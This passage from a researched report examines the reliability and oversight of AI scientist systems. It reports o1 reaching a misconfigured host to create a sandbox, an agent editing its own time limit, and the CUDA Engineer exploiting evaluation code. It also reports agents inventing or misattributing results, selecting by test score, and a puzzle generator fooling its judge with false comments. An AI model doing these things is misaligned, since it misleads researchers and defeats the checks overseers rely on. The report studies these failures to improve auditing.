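Alexander accepts Koppel's explanation, but he is uncomfortable with how easily it settles the matter. He compares it to the history of tests for machine intelligence. Chess seemed a good test until 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through possible moves. Matching pronouns to the right nouns in ambiguous sentences was another test, until language models learned to do it. Each time, people looked at how the machine had succeeded and decided the test didn't measure real intelligence.

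Alexander thinks the same thing is happening with danger, and he fears that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He writes that people in 2010 would have agreed on the signs of a dangerous AI. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do unwanted things that nobody had programmed, and try to edit its own code to gain power or hack its way out of its testing environment. He believes AI systems have done all these things, and that each time a dull technical explanation made the event seem unimportant.

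His other main example is a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The testers asked o1 to get into a protected file and report its contents, but a mistake in the setup had put the file out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the computer that it shouldn't have been able to use, and created a new sandbox containing the file. OpenAI called this benign troubleshooting of the kind it expected from its models. In the same sentence, it wrote that the example reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". OpenAI evidently saw no conflict between the two descriptions, and a model can indeed be troubleshooting while also acquiring access that nobody meant to give it.

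The strongest reply to Alexander is that some changes in the standard are justified. An AI that edits its own code seemed frightening in 2010 because people pictured an agent that understood a restriction and removed it to do something its makers didn't want. A model that changes a number in a file it has permission to edit, with no rule against the change, lacks most of those features. And since the edits were to the experiment script, the danger sign of an AI editing its own code may not have appeared yet, at least in this system. The o1 case is closer because the model reached something outside the space its testers had prepared, although they had asked it to hack.

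Alexander concedes much of this. He agrees that nobody should have declared intelligence solved after ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and admits that he can't say people are wrong to stay calm. His argument still counts against explanations made after the fact. Almost any program behavior has a mechanical cause that someone can find by reading the code and logs, so finding one doesn't show that the behavior is harmless. It would help to agree before a test on which result would be alarming, so that nobody can change the standard afterward.

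### The AI CUDA Engineer: gaming an evaluation

The repair reading relies on a confusing prompt and an error message that made the edit a natural response. The behavior of a later Sakana AI system is harder to explain this way. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors, to speed up common machine learning operations.

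The system first translates ordinary machine learning code into a kernel and checks that both give the same results. It then prompts several language models for faster versions and tests each version. The prompt includes up to five of the correct kernels found so far, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples of what has worked. In February 2025, Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as the originals for 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52x, and some operations reached 50x or more.

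Outside analysts then failed to confirm the speedups Sakana AI had claimed. By February 24, four days after the paper's date, the company had issued a statement admitting the problem. According to the statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

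The company described the wider problem more fully that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from the same benchmark, but only 1.49 times without the tasks that had loopholes. Some kernels passed the benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Language models could exploit the benchmark by skipping redundant operations or by writing code that worked only for particular inputs.

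These figures come from the newer system, so they don't measure how inflated the February results were, but they do confirm that the problem went beyond a single bug in the evaluation code. The benchmark was partly at fault. Lange and colleagues note that the evaluation organization METR had already found problems with about 40 of the benchmark's tasks, including inefficient baselines that were easy to beat.

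Other researchers now check Sakana AI's published kernels before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel listed as correct in Sakana AI's archive. If the kernel gamed the test or merely called existing PyTorch functions, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

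Koppel's explanation doesn't cover this case. The task was to write kernels that were both correct and fast, and skipping the correctness check was not a natural way to fix an error. But the case doesn't show that a model set out to cheat either. The system kept any kernel that was fast and seemed correct, whatever the reason. A model could have written a faulty kernel by accident. If the fault happened to get past the check, the system would keep the kernel and could include it as an example in the next prompt. Models could then copy the fault into later kernels without planning to.

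The CUDA case therefore supports one part of the evasion reading, that a system can get around a check whether or not any model in it intends to. It is less useful for explaining the timeout edit, because the repair loop in The AI Scientist did not select among many competing versions of a script by speed. The model's own response to the error message matters more there. Lange and colleagues addressed the CUDA problem by changing the test. Their new benchmark runs each kernel with varied inputs and starting values, which makes it harder for a kernel to pass by exploiting one particular setup.

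### An experiment that would separate the readings

An experimenter could give the same agent the same slow experiment under three sets of instructions. The first would leave out the time limit, as the 2024 instructions did. The second would state the limit as a fact, for example that each run can last up to two minutes. The third would state the limit and forbid the agent to change it.

| Instructions | If the edits come from missing information | If the agent treats limits as obstacles |
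|---|---|---|
| Limit not mentioned | Frequent edits | Frequent edits |
| Limit mentioned | Somewhat fewer edits | About as many edits |
| Changing the limit forbidden | Almost no edits | Edits continue |

Both readings predict frequent edits when the instructions leave out the limit, so the 2024 incidents are consistent with either. Their predictions differ most clearly for runs where the instructions forbid the change. Runs where the instructions only mention the limit show whether the agent respects it without being ordered to.

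The limit should be a number in experiment.py, so that the agent can change it. The harness should have a second, higher limit to stop any run that gets past the first. The experiment should be too slow as written but have a legitimate solution, such as training fewer models. All the runs should use the same model, script and error message. A limit of two minutes would be long enough for a small experiment. At that limit, 100 overruns for each set of instructions would take 10 hours in total, compared with 600 hours under the original two-hour limit.

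The main result would be the share of overruns after which the agent edits the limit. Suppose that this share is 40% when the instructions don't mention the limit and 10% when they forbid changing it. The difference is 30 percentage points, and with 100 overruns in each group its standard error is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 19 to 41 points. This would be good evidence that missing information explains a large part of the behavior. The remaining 10% would be more worrying than the original incidents, because in those runs the agent would have broken a rule in its instructions. Even with no edits in 100 overruns, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

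Some edits in the last group could come from forgetting. After several rounds of code and error messages, an instruction from the start of the run may have little influence on what the model writes. The experimenter could repeat the rule in the error message for half of the runs and see whether the edits stop. To test Koppel's explanation, she could vary the request that follows a timeout. If the agent often edits the limit when told to fix the error, but rarely when told to make the experiment faster, the wording of the request is a large part of the cause.

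A low rate of edits would be harder to interpret than a high one, because an agent that suspects a test might follow rules that it would break elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues describe how Claude 3 Opus, when asked to find a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents, remarked that someone might have put the sentence there to test it. The experiment should therefore look as much as possible like an ordinary research run.

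Testing models from 2024 alongside current ones would be useful. If newer models edit the limit less often than older ones when the instructions don't mention it, that would suggest they are better at recognizing unstated rules. If newer models edit it more often than older ones when the instructions forbid doing so, that would strongly support the evasion reading.

The experimenter should also read the notes the agent writes after each experiment. An agent that changed the limit by mistake would have no reason to omit the change. If agents often changed a limit they were forbidden to change and then described the run as if it had kept to the original, it would be hard to explain the behavior as confusion.

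## The view that unreliable results are the larger hazard

Another view of AI scientist systems is that their main danger is plausible research that is wrong and takes a lot of work to check, and that edited time limits and runaway scripts distract from it. This view starts from the difficulty of noticing a wrong result in a finished paper, which looks much as it would if the result were right. The timeout edit was easier to notice because it changed a number in a script, and anyone who opened the file could see it.

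Wrong research becomes a safety problem when someone builds on it. A laboratory could spend a year on a drug target that came from a faulty analysis, or a company could adopt a training method after reading that it does no harm. An AI agent could also build on an error. The AI Scientist can use its review scores to guide later ideas, so a false result with a good score could shape the next round of research before a person has read it. This couldn't have happened in the 2024 runs, because Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the scores, and nobody has yet reported a case of it.

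### What the developers found in 2024

An early version of the writing prompt required The AI Scientist to always include confidence intervals and ablation studies, which remove one component at a time. The system had a small computing budget and hadn't always run those experiments. When it hadn't, it sometimes invented a whole table of ablation results. Lu and colleagues say this was rare and that they fixed it by telling the system to include only results it had directly observed.

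Despite the instruction, the system still frequently made up smaller details it hadn't been given, such as the hardware it ran on. In a paper the developers examined closely, it wrote that the experiments used V100 graphics processors, when they had used the newer H100, and it guessed the version of its main software library. It also described a change in one score from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower scores were better. The main numerical results in this paper, however, matched the experiment logs exactly. A careful reader could catch the false improvement from the printed numbers, but would have to know which hardware was used to catch the wrong processor.

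The language modeling experiments produced errors that are harder to see. A language model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text that may be a single character. Researchers often score it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A few of The AI Scientist's ideas lowered perplexity by leaking information from future tokens into the prediction.

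To see how such a leak works, suppose a text consists of As and Bs, each chosen by a coin toss. No model can predict a coin toss, so the best possible perplexity is 2. Now suppose the system adds a feature that is meant to capture a passage's overall style and gives the model the number of As in each four-letter passage. For the passage ABBA, the model receives the number 2 before it predicts the first letter.

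| Next letter | Probability without the leak | Probability with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 (two As among four letters) |
| B | 1/2 | 2/3 (one A left among three) |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 (one A left among two) |
| A | 1/2 | 1 (only an A is left) |
| All four letters | 1/16 | 1/6 |
| Perplexity | 16^(1/4) = 2 | 6^(1/4) ≈ 1.57 |

The perplexity falls by more than a fifth, although the letters are as unpredictable as before. When the model generates new text, the later letters don't exist yet, so there is no count to use and the gain disappears. But the code runs without an error, and the paper accurately reports the number the experiment printed. To find the problem, someone has to read the code and work out what information the model should have at each step.

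Lu and colleagues advise checking the code by hand before trusting a result, and treating the papers as hints of promising ideas. The advice is sensible but hard to follow when an hour of an expert's time costs more than generating the paper.

### An outside test of The AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template-based system themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Their template trained a simple film recommendation algorithm on MovieLens 100k, a small public dataset of film ratings, and they asked for ways to make such algorithms use less energy. GPT-4o generated ten ideas, and the researchers added two.

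Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't fix. The other seven became papers, at an average cost of $6. Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

One completed experiment tested a way to save energy during cross-validation, which estimates how well a model works by splitting the data into parts and testing the model on each part in turn. The new method was meant to adjust the number of parts along the way. The system's plan was to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two every time. The system also did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared to perform better than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues consider impossible because the new method can only save energy.

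Another paper presented an energy-saving algorithm that reduced training time from 116 seconds to 115 but increased memory use. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but didn't identify any of the most serious flaws.

Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline. They think an instructor who didn't look closely at the code or experiments might give such a paper a passing grade. The test used one dataset, one template and one language model, so its failure rates may not hold elsewhere. But the outside testers did run into the same kinds of error that the developers had reported.

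### Flaws that survive when the numbers are real

A paper can mislead readers even if every number in it comes from a real experiment. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four flaws that can cause this in the template-free version of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that takes a project from literature review to written report.

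They invented a task so that the language models couldn't have seen the answers during training. The task is to classify a row of colored shapes as "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule, for example that the row must have exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. They then set up a separate test for each flaw:

| Flaw | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist, template-free |
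|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Pick four of 20 datasets without knowing how hard they are | Picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs that made a choice | The easiest group rose from 18.0% to 47.1% of choices when the prompt included the best known scores |
| Training on test data | Wrong labels limit honest accuracy to 70% or 80% | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Reporting a flattering metric | Choose between two equally valid metrics that disagree | Choice depended on which metric the prompt listed first | Often reported both, but sometimes replaced them with others |
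| Selecting results by test score | Reverse the test scores of five candidate experiments | Chose the worst candidate in 10% of trials, up from 1% | Chose the worst candidate in 49% of trials, up from 0% |

The check for training on test data uses deliberately corrupted labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned the rule perfectly will agree with only 80% of them, and a higher score suggests that it was trained on the test labels. The template-free system exceeded the limit set by the corrupted labels in five of 20 runs and reached 100% in three of them. Luo and colleagues read the code and found that these scores arose because the system had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, not because it had trained on test data. Some of the system's papers didn't mention the replacement.

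Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. In one of them, the logged reason for using made-up data was faster training or prototyping. Unlike the timeout edit, swapping in a smaller dataset shortens a slow experiment without exceeding any limit, but a reader who doesn't know about the swap will misunderstand the result.

Selecting results by test score was the clearest flaw in both systems. Researchers keep a test set aside for one final check, because picking the best of many test scores rewards luck. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on its own random set of 1,000 examples. Each score will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will average about 72.7%. A researcher who reports only the best score will claim an improvement of about 2.7 points that doesn't exist.

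Luo and colleagues measured this habit with five candidate experiments ranked from best to worst on their training and validation scores, the proper basis for choosing. They reversed the order of the test scores, so the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist's selection component picked this candidate almost half the time. The designers of the two systems let this component see the test results, and they could remove much of the bias by hiding those results until the end.

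### What an auditor can find in the logs

Any of these flaws may be invisible in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues tested this by assembling 200 projects for each flaw, half with the flaw and half without. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then judged whether each project had the flaw, given either the paper alone or the paper with the trace logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
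|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as a coin toss with only the papers, but was right about three-quarters of the time when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code for any paper that an AI system produces. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a later analysis of AI research and peer review, cites a 2026 version of their study with somewhat higher figures, 53.7% with the papers alone and 81.5% with the logs and code.

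The experiment has two weaknesses. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and logs. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers also used only a language model as the auditor. A human expert might learn more from a paper, although even an expert can't see an experiment the paper leaves out.

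An accuracy of 74% is also less useful than it seems when few papers are flawed. With full access, the auditor caught 78.3% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. If ten of 100 papers had the flaw, it would flag about eight of them and 27 of the other 90. Only about one warning in four or five would be correct, and a person would have to work through all 35, so checking would still take a lot of work even though the logs make it possible.

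### Kosmos: sources for every statement

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, cites either a published paper or a notebook with the relevant code for every statement in its reports. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos analyzes the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports produced by the system they had developed. The experts didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. They marked 79.4% of the statements as supported: 85.5% of those from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature, and 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation.

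The percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. Because there were only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The developers also chose the three reports as representative examples. Still, the pattern is worrying because people are more likely to act on an interpretation than on a single measurement.

Errors also add up when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it needs three statements to be true, each has a 79.4% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are true is:

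0.794 × 0.794 × 0.794 ≈ 0.50

In practice the errors may come in clusters, which would make the chance higher for most conclusions and much lower for a few.

One of the developers' own examples shows how a strong analysis can lead to an overconfident interpretation. Kosmos received unpublished data on the brain chemistry of mice whose bodies had cooled. It reached the same main conclusion as the human team, that cooling mostly affects nucleotide processing, and its estimates for the 15 leading substances nearly matched theirs. It then ruled out one explanation for the change, but Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this because they showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the mice were producing it. A reader could find the right code through the cited notebook but would need to know some biochemistry to see the problem.

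### Will better models cure the errors?

Lu and colleagues expected the trustworthiness of The AI Scientist to "increase dramatically" as language models improved. Most of the errors described so far come from models of 2024 and 2025, so they could be out of date. Tests of newer models partly support this view.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for graphics processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

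Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In the study by Beel and colleagues, by contrast, almost half of the experiments had ended in coding errors. But the agents' scientific judgment was poor. They dropped promising ideas after small tests and rarely started over when an approach failed. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". A second attempt at the same question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

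Some findings count against the fear of plausible but false research. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims that the evidence contradicted, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. In five known cases, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check such work, and it caught all five errors before they reached the final papers.

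Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team had already said publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They have released the reviews so that others can judge.

The results of a larger test were less encouraging. In a 2026 benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. A language model audited the code, logs and paper from each attempt, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed its integrity check. To find out what had gone wrong in the others, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand in *Beyond fabrication*.

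The study found little overt cheating. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might train a model twice, get 81% and 86%, and report the 86% as the result of the settings that had produced 81%. An automated test that searches the files for each number in the agent's paper would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

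Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also uses the words around a number to work out which experiment it should come from. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable.

The pass rate of 21 in 135 depends heavily on the auditor. On a sample of 30 submissions, a different model with a different setup passed twice as many as the original auditor did. Even if the pass rate doubled across the whole benchmark, about two-thirds of the submissions would still fail.

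Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection briefly or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the selection that broke the task's rules. Luo and colleagues found the same statistical mistake in the design of older systems, but in InnovationEval the agents themselves did the selecting.

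Newer models crash less often and seem to invent fewer numbers outright, but they still misreport what they did and draw conclusions their evidence doesn't support. These errors are harder to find than a placeholder or a missing figure, and as the writing improves, the paper alone becomes a worse guide to the quality of the work. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a test of coding agents called ResearchArena, where automated reviewers who read only the papers rated the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviewers who also examined the code and results found this rating too generous.

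### Are safety failures really failures of auditability?

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the argument in their August survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*. They organize the whole field around what they call the verification gap, the difference between what a system can produce and what anyone can check, and title one section "Safety, Integrity, and Governance as Auditability Failures".

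There is a good case for this view, because people can respond to an invented table, a hidden change of dataset or an edited time limit only if they can find out about it. If a system's developers don't keep and share the evidence, outsiders can't tell a safe run from an unsafe one, and the developers may not be able to either. The dispute over the timeout edit, for example, continues largely because nobody has matched the published image to a log.

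The records needed to check a result are often missing. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems, most of them built on language models. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. The Robot Scientist program, which automated experiments on yeast genes two decades ago, shows that better records are possible. It logged its hypotheses and their origins in a machine-readable form.

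Even a public repository may not be enough to verify a result. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 188 repositories that research agents had produced and couldn't reliably verify 92 of them, in 79 cases because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. They treat these repositories as unverifiable rather than wrong.

For the rest, they recommend both reading the code and running it. If an agent has typed its result directly into the script, running the script will reproduce the number, and only reading the code will reveal that nothing was computed. Running the code is also necessary because code that looks correct may never have produced the number in the paper.

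The main objection is that auditability does not address harm that happens while a system is running. A complete log would have recorded the new processes created when The AI Scientist relaunched its own script, as well as the terabyte of checkpoints, but someone would still have had to intervene. One of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied committed an access token, a kind of password for software, to its code repository. The logs made it possible to find this mistake, but a token in a public repository can be stolen within minutes, so an audit at the end of a six-day run would come too late.

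Watching a run as it happens, which a defender could count as part of auditing, prevents harm only if the monitor can also halt the program or block the action. The protection then comes from control over the system as well as from a good record.

Which hazard is larger also depends on what a system is allowed to do. If an agent only proposes hypotheses, as Google's co-scientist does, nearly all of the risk comes from what people do with them. If an agent has credentials, network access and a shared machine, one bad command could do more damage than many bad papers. The evidence for unreliable results is stronger so far because researchers have counted them, finding them in four of seven papers in one test and 114 of 135 submissions in another. Nobody has published a comparable rate for harmful actions during runs. The comparison therefore shows only which problem is better documented, and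 a rare but serious accident could still outweigh a common error that someone catches before acting on it.

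## Do agents that review other agents provide oversight?

AI scientist systems produce more text and code than their users can read, so developers have given part of the checking for errors to **reviewer agents**, which criticize, score or screen other agents' work. The AI Scientist, Google's co-scientist and the Virtual Lab all have at least one.

There is a strong case for building criticism into the system. The Virtual Lab keeps a transcript of every meeting, but meetings take only seconds or minutes, and many run in parallel. James Zou, who led the project, says in Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* that by the time he has had his morning coffee, the agents have "already had hundreds of research discussions". Nobody will read hundreds of transcripts a day, but a critic that takes part in every meeting processes all of them.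 It can also object before the group acts, which a person reading the transcript that evening can't do.

Reviewer agents are also cheap, since a review adds only a few model calls to a paper that cost less than $15 to produce in 2024. Developers can measure a reviewer agent's mistakes by running it on a thousand old papers whose outcomes they already know, which is rarely possible with a human committee. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents reviewing the work of their own helpers caught all five known cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented a result.

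A reviewer agent that reads everything helps only if it recognizes what is wrong. It may miss the same errors as the author agent if the two are similar, and an author agent that gets many attempts may eventually produce something the reviewer wrongly accepts.

### The Automated Reviewer: as accurate as people, with the opposite errors

The Automated Reviewer reads the PDF of a finished paper and merges five reviews into one verdict. In 2026, Lu and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's o4-mini and compared its decisions with the real ones at ICLR. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives about 0.5. The Automated Reviewer reached 0.69 on papers from 2017 to 2024, but o4-mini's training data may have included some of those decisions. On papers from 2025,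 which can't have been in that data, the reviewer reached 0.66.

The human figure is also 0.66, and Lu and colleagues conclude that their reviewer performs about as well as people. However, the two kinds of reviewer make opposite mistakes:

| Measure | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate (weak papers it accepts) | 0.52 | 0.17 |
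| False negative rate (good papers it rejects) | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accepting weak work and rejecting good work, so a lenient reviewer and a strict one can get the same score. For oversight, accepting weak work is usually the more serious error, and the Automated Reviewer does about three times worse on it.

Suppose a set of 100 papers includes 56 that the conference rejected, the same proportion as in the 2025 test.

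| | With the Automated Reviewer's error rates | With the human error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Weak papers accepted | 56 × 0.52 ≈ 29 | 56 × 0.17 ≈ 10 |
| Good papers accepted | 44 × 0.83 ≈ 37 | 44 × 0.48 ≈ 21 |
| All papers accepted | 66 | 31 |
| Share of accepted papers that deserved rejection | 44% | 31% |

The Automated Reviewer accepts 29 of the 56 weak papers, and they make up 44% of everything it accepts. It classifies 63% of papers correctly, only seven points more than if it rejected every paper. Its rejections are more informative, since 27 of the roughly 34 papers it rejects are weak. It could therefore work as a first filter that rarely discards good research, with people reading whatever passes. It is much too lenient to be the last check before someone relies on a result.

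The comparison with human reviewers is only approximate, because the Automated Reviewer judged ICLR papers and the human error rates come from NeurIPS. In 2021, the NeurIPS organizers sent roughly a tenth of their submissions to two independent committees, and the human error rates describe how often those committees disagreed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but say that no closer comparison is possible, because ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that releases all its decisions, and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment of its kind. The mismatch probably doesn't explain all of the difference in false positive rates. The Automated Reviewer's rate of 0.52 has a margin of error of 0.10, and even 0.42 would be more than twice the human rate.

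The reviewer's usefulness also depends on how many of the papers it receives are weak. If 90 of the 100 papers deserved rejection, the same error rates would let through about 47 weak papers and 8 good ones, so 85% of the accepted papers would be weak. A system that produces many weak papers could easily create this situation.

These rates are for papers written by people, though, and the reviewer may treat machine-written papers differently. In the test by Beel and colleagues, it recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious flaws. Those reviews would have been little help to someone deciding whether the experiments were worth repairing.

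Lu and colleagues also use the reviewer to measure their own system's progress. Papers score higher when they come from newer language models or from runs with more computing time, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that future versions will be much more capable. They may be right, but a newer model could also score higher by writing more persuasively about research of the same quality, and a reviewer that reads only the PDF would have trouble telling the difference. Lu and colleagues warn that wide use of the reviewer could lower the quality of peer review and introduce bias.

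### Google's co-scientist: screening goals and hypotheses

Google's co-scientist checks for safety at two points. It can reject an unsafe research goal before any work starts. Later, the reflection agent examines each hypothesis for "correctness, quality, and safety", according to Google Cloud. The second check is necessary because a harmless goal can lead to a dangerous hypothesis. For example, a project on why a drug fails against some bacteria could produce a proposal for making bacteria resistant.

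In 2025, the developers tested the first of these checks by seeing whether the co-scientist would reject 1,200 adversarial research goals. The goals varied in complexity and covered 40 biomedical and scientific topics, and the developers used leading language models to help assemble them. They reported that the co-scientist passed every check, but called the analysis preliminary. They considered the goals too sensitive to publish but offered them to other researchers on request.

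Those 1,200 goals were not a random sample of what malicious users would ask. If they had been, a perfect result would put the true failure rate below about 0.25%, with 95% confidence. But a determined person can rephrase a request many times after a refusal, and may think of approaches that the language models did not. The developers also didn't report how many legitimate goals the system refused, and a system that refused every goal would pass the same test. The test covered only the goals, so it doesn't measure how often the reflection agent catches a dangerous hypothesis that grew out of an acceptable goal.

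In May 2026, Google DeepMind said that Co-Scientist had gone through further internal and external safety evaluations, including independent tests for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains. The company then built custom safety classifiers to flag unethical research goals and limit the unsafe information that the system shows.

| Safety work on the co-scientist | What Google has disclosed |
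|---|---|
| Adversarial goals, 2025 | Number of goals and topics, and the overall result; the goals themselves only on request |
| CBRN evaluations, May 2026 | That they took place; the announcement gives no results |
| Custom classifiers, May 2026 | Their purpose; the announcement gives no error rates |

Google DeepMind says it developed the classifiers from its evaluation findings, so the evaluators probably found weaknesses that the existing safeguards didn't cover, even though an earlier version of the system had passed all 1,200 checks. Google has good reasons to keep the details of a biological misuse test private. It could still publish the share of dangerous requests and the share of ordinary requests that the classifiers block, since neither number would help an attacker much.

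More evidence is available on how well the agents judge scientific quality. In 2025, experts ranked the co-scientist's output against that of three other models on 11 research goals and, on average, preferred the co-scientist's. The developers thought the experts' preferences agreed with the system's own Elo ratings, but cautioned that the sample was small. They also asked several language models to do the same ranking. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1 put the co-scientist first, so the result did not depend entirely on Gemini evaluating its own output.

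Reviewer agents can miss flaws that a human expert would catch. In one project, the co-scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for various cancers. An oncologist removed the implausible proposals, including pamidronate, a bone-strengthening drug, before a panel of six specialists rated the rest. Studies had linked drugs of this type to better outcomes in patients whose cancer had spread to the bone, but the benefit came mainly from preventing fractures and similar problems, with little sign that the drugs acted on the tumors. A reviewer agent that checks claims against the literature will find those studies and may count them as support for the proposal.

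Google has since extended Co-Scientist to also run experiments and write papers. In 450 double-blind reviews of the papers, 30 experts found that the system's reliability modules reduced invented content and plagiarism and made the research safer. This is better evidence than an automatic rating because the reviewers were people who did not know which setup had produced each paper.

### The Virtual Lab's critic

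Every Virtual Lab project includes a critic agent, but it is hard to find out what errors the critic has caught. Stanford University's account describes the critic's role, and a review of the project's preprint on PREreview, a site where researchers post comments on preprints, calls the critic helpful, but neither gives an example of an error it caught. The review also says that the critic could introduce misleading conclusions if nobody supervised it. A critic can do this by raising a plausible but false objection, which may lead the other agents to abandon a good approach.

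According to the review on PREreview, people had to correct basic mistakes in reading and writing files and bugs in the way the agents ran their tools. They also prompted the system at each step of the design process, from scoring protein sequences with one program to modeling structures and estimating binding with others. When the agents held several parallel meetings on the same question, people helped choose the best outcome.

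Zou estimates that he and his colleagues intervene about 1% of the time. That figure is compatible with the review, because a brief correction can be essential. A person can tell an agent in a few words that it has the wrong file path, but without that correction the pipeline stops. It is therefore hard to tell from the share of interventions how well the project would have gone without people.

The PREreview comments also point out that the preprint did not compare the Virtual Lab with simpler setups, such as ChatGPT alone or the same prompts without the team of agents, or measure how much the results varied between runs. Without such comparisons, we can't tell how much of the project's success came from the critic. The nanobodies that bound to new variants show that the agents, software and people together could produce useful designs, but that result would be just as consistent with a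 critic that contributed nothing.

Researchers could test the critic directly by planting known errors, such as a wrong unit or an unsuitable protein model, in a set of project plans. They could then run the meetings with the critic, without it, and with an extra specialist in its place. The extra specialist is a control, because any additional agent gives the team another chance to notice a mistake. The researchers would then count how many planted errors remained in the final plans and how many sound decisions the team had dropped.

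### When the author finds the judge's mistakes

Dharna and colleagues describe two systems in which one program produced work, a model judged it, and the judge's mistakes shaped the results.

The first system, ACES, generates programming puzzles. A language model receives a set of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation, and writes a puzzle and solution that should require them. After the system checks that the code is correct, a second model labels the skills the puzzle actually needs. The system stores the puzzle under that label in an archive meant to cover as many combinations of skills as possible.

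In one experiment, the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator began to put long comments at the top of its code, where it claimed that the puzzle required complex skills, but the code was simple and unrelated to them. The labeler copied the skills from the comments, so most of the archive filled up and the system seemed to have produced a wide variety of difficult puzzles.

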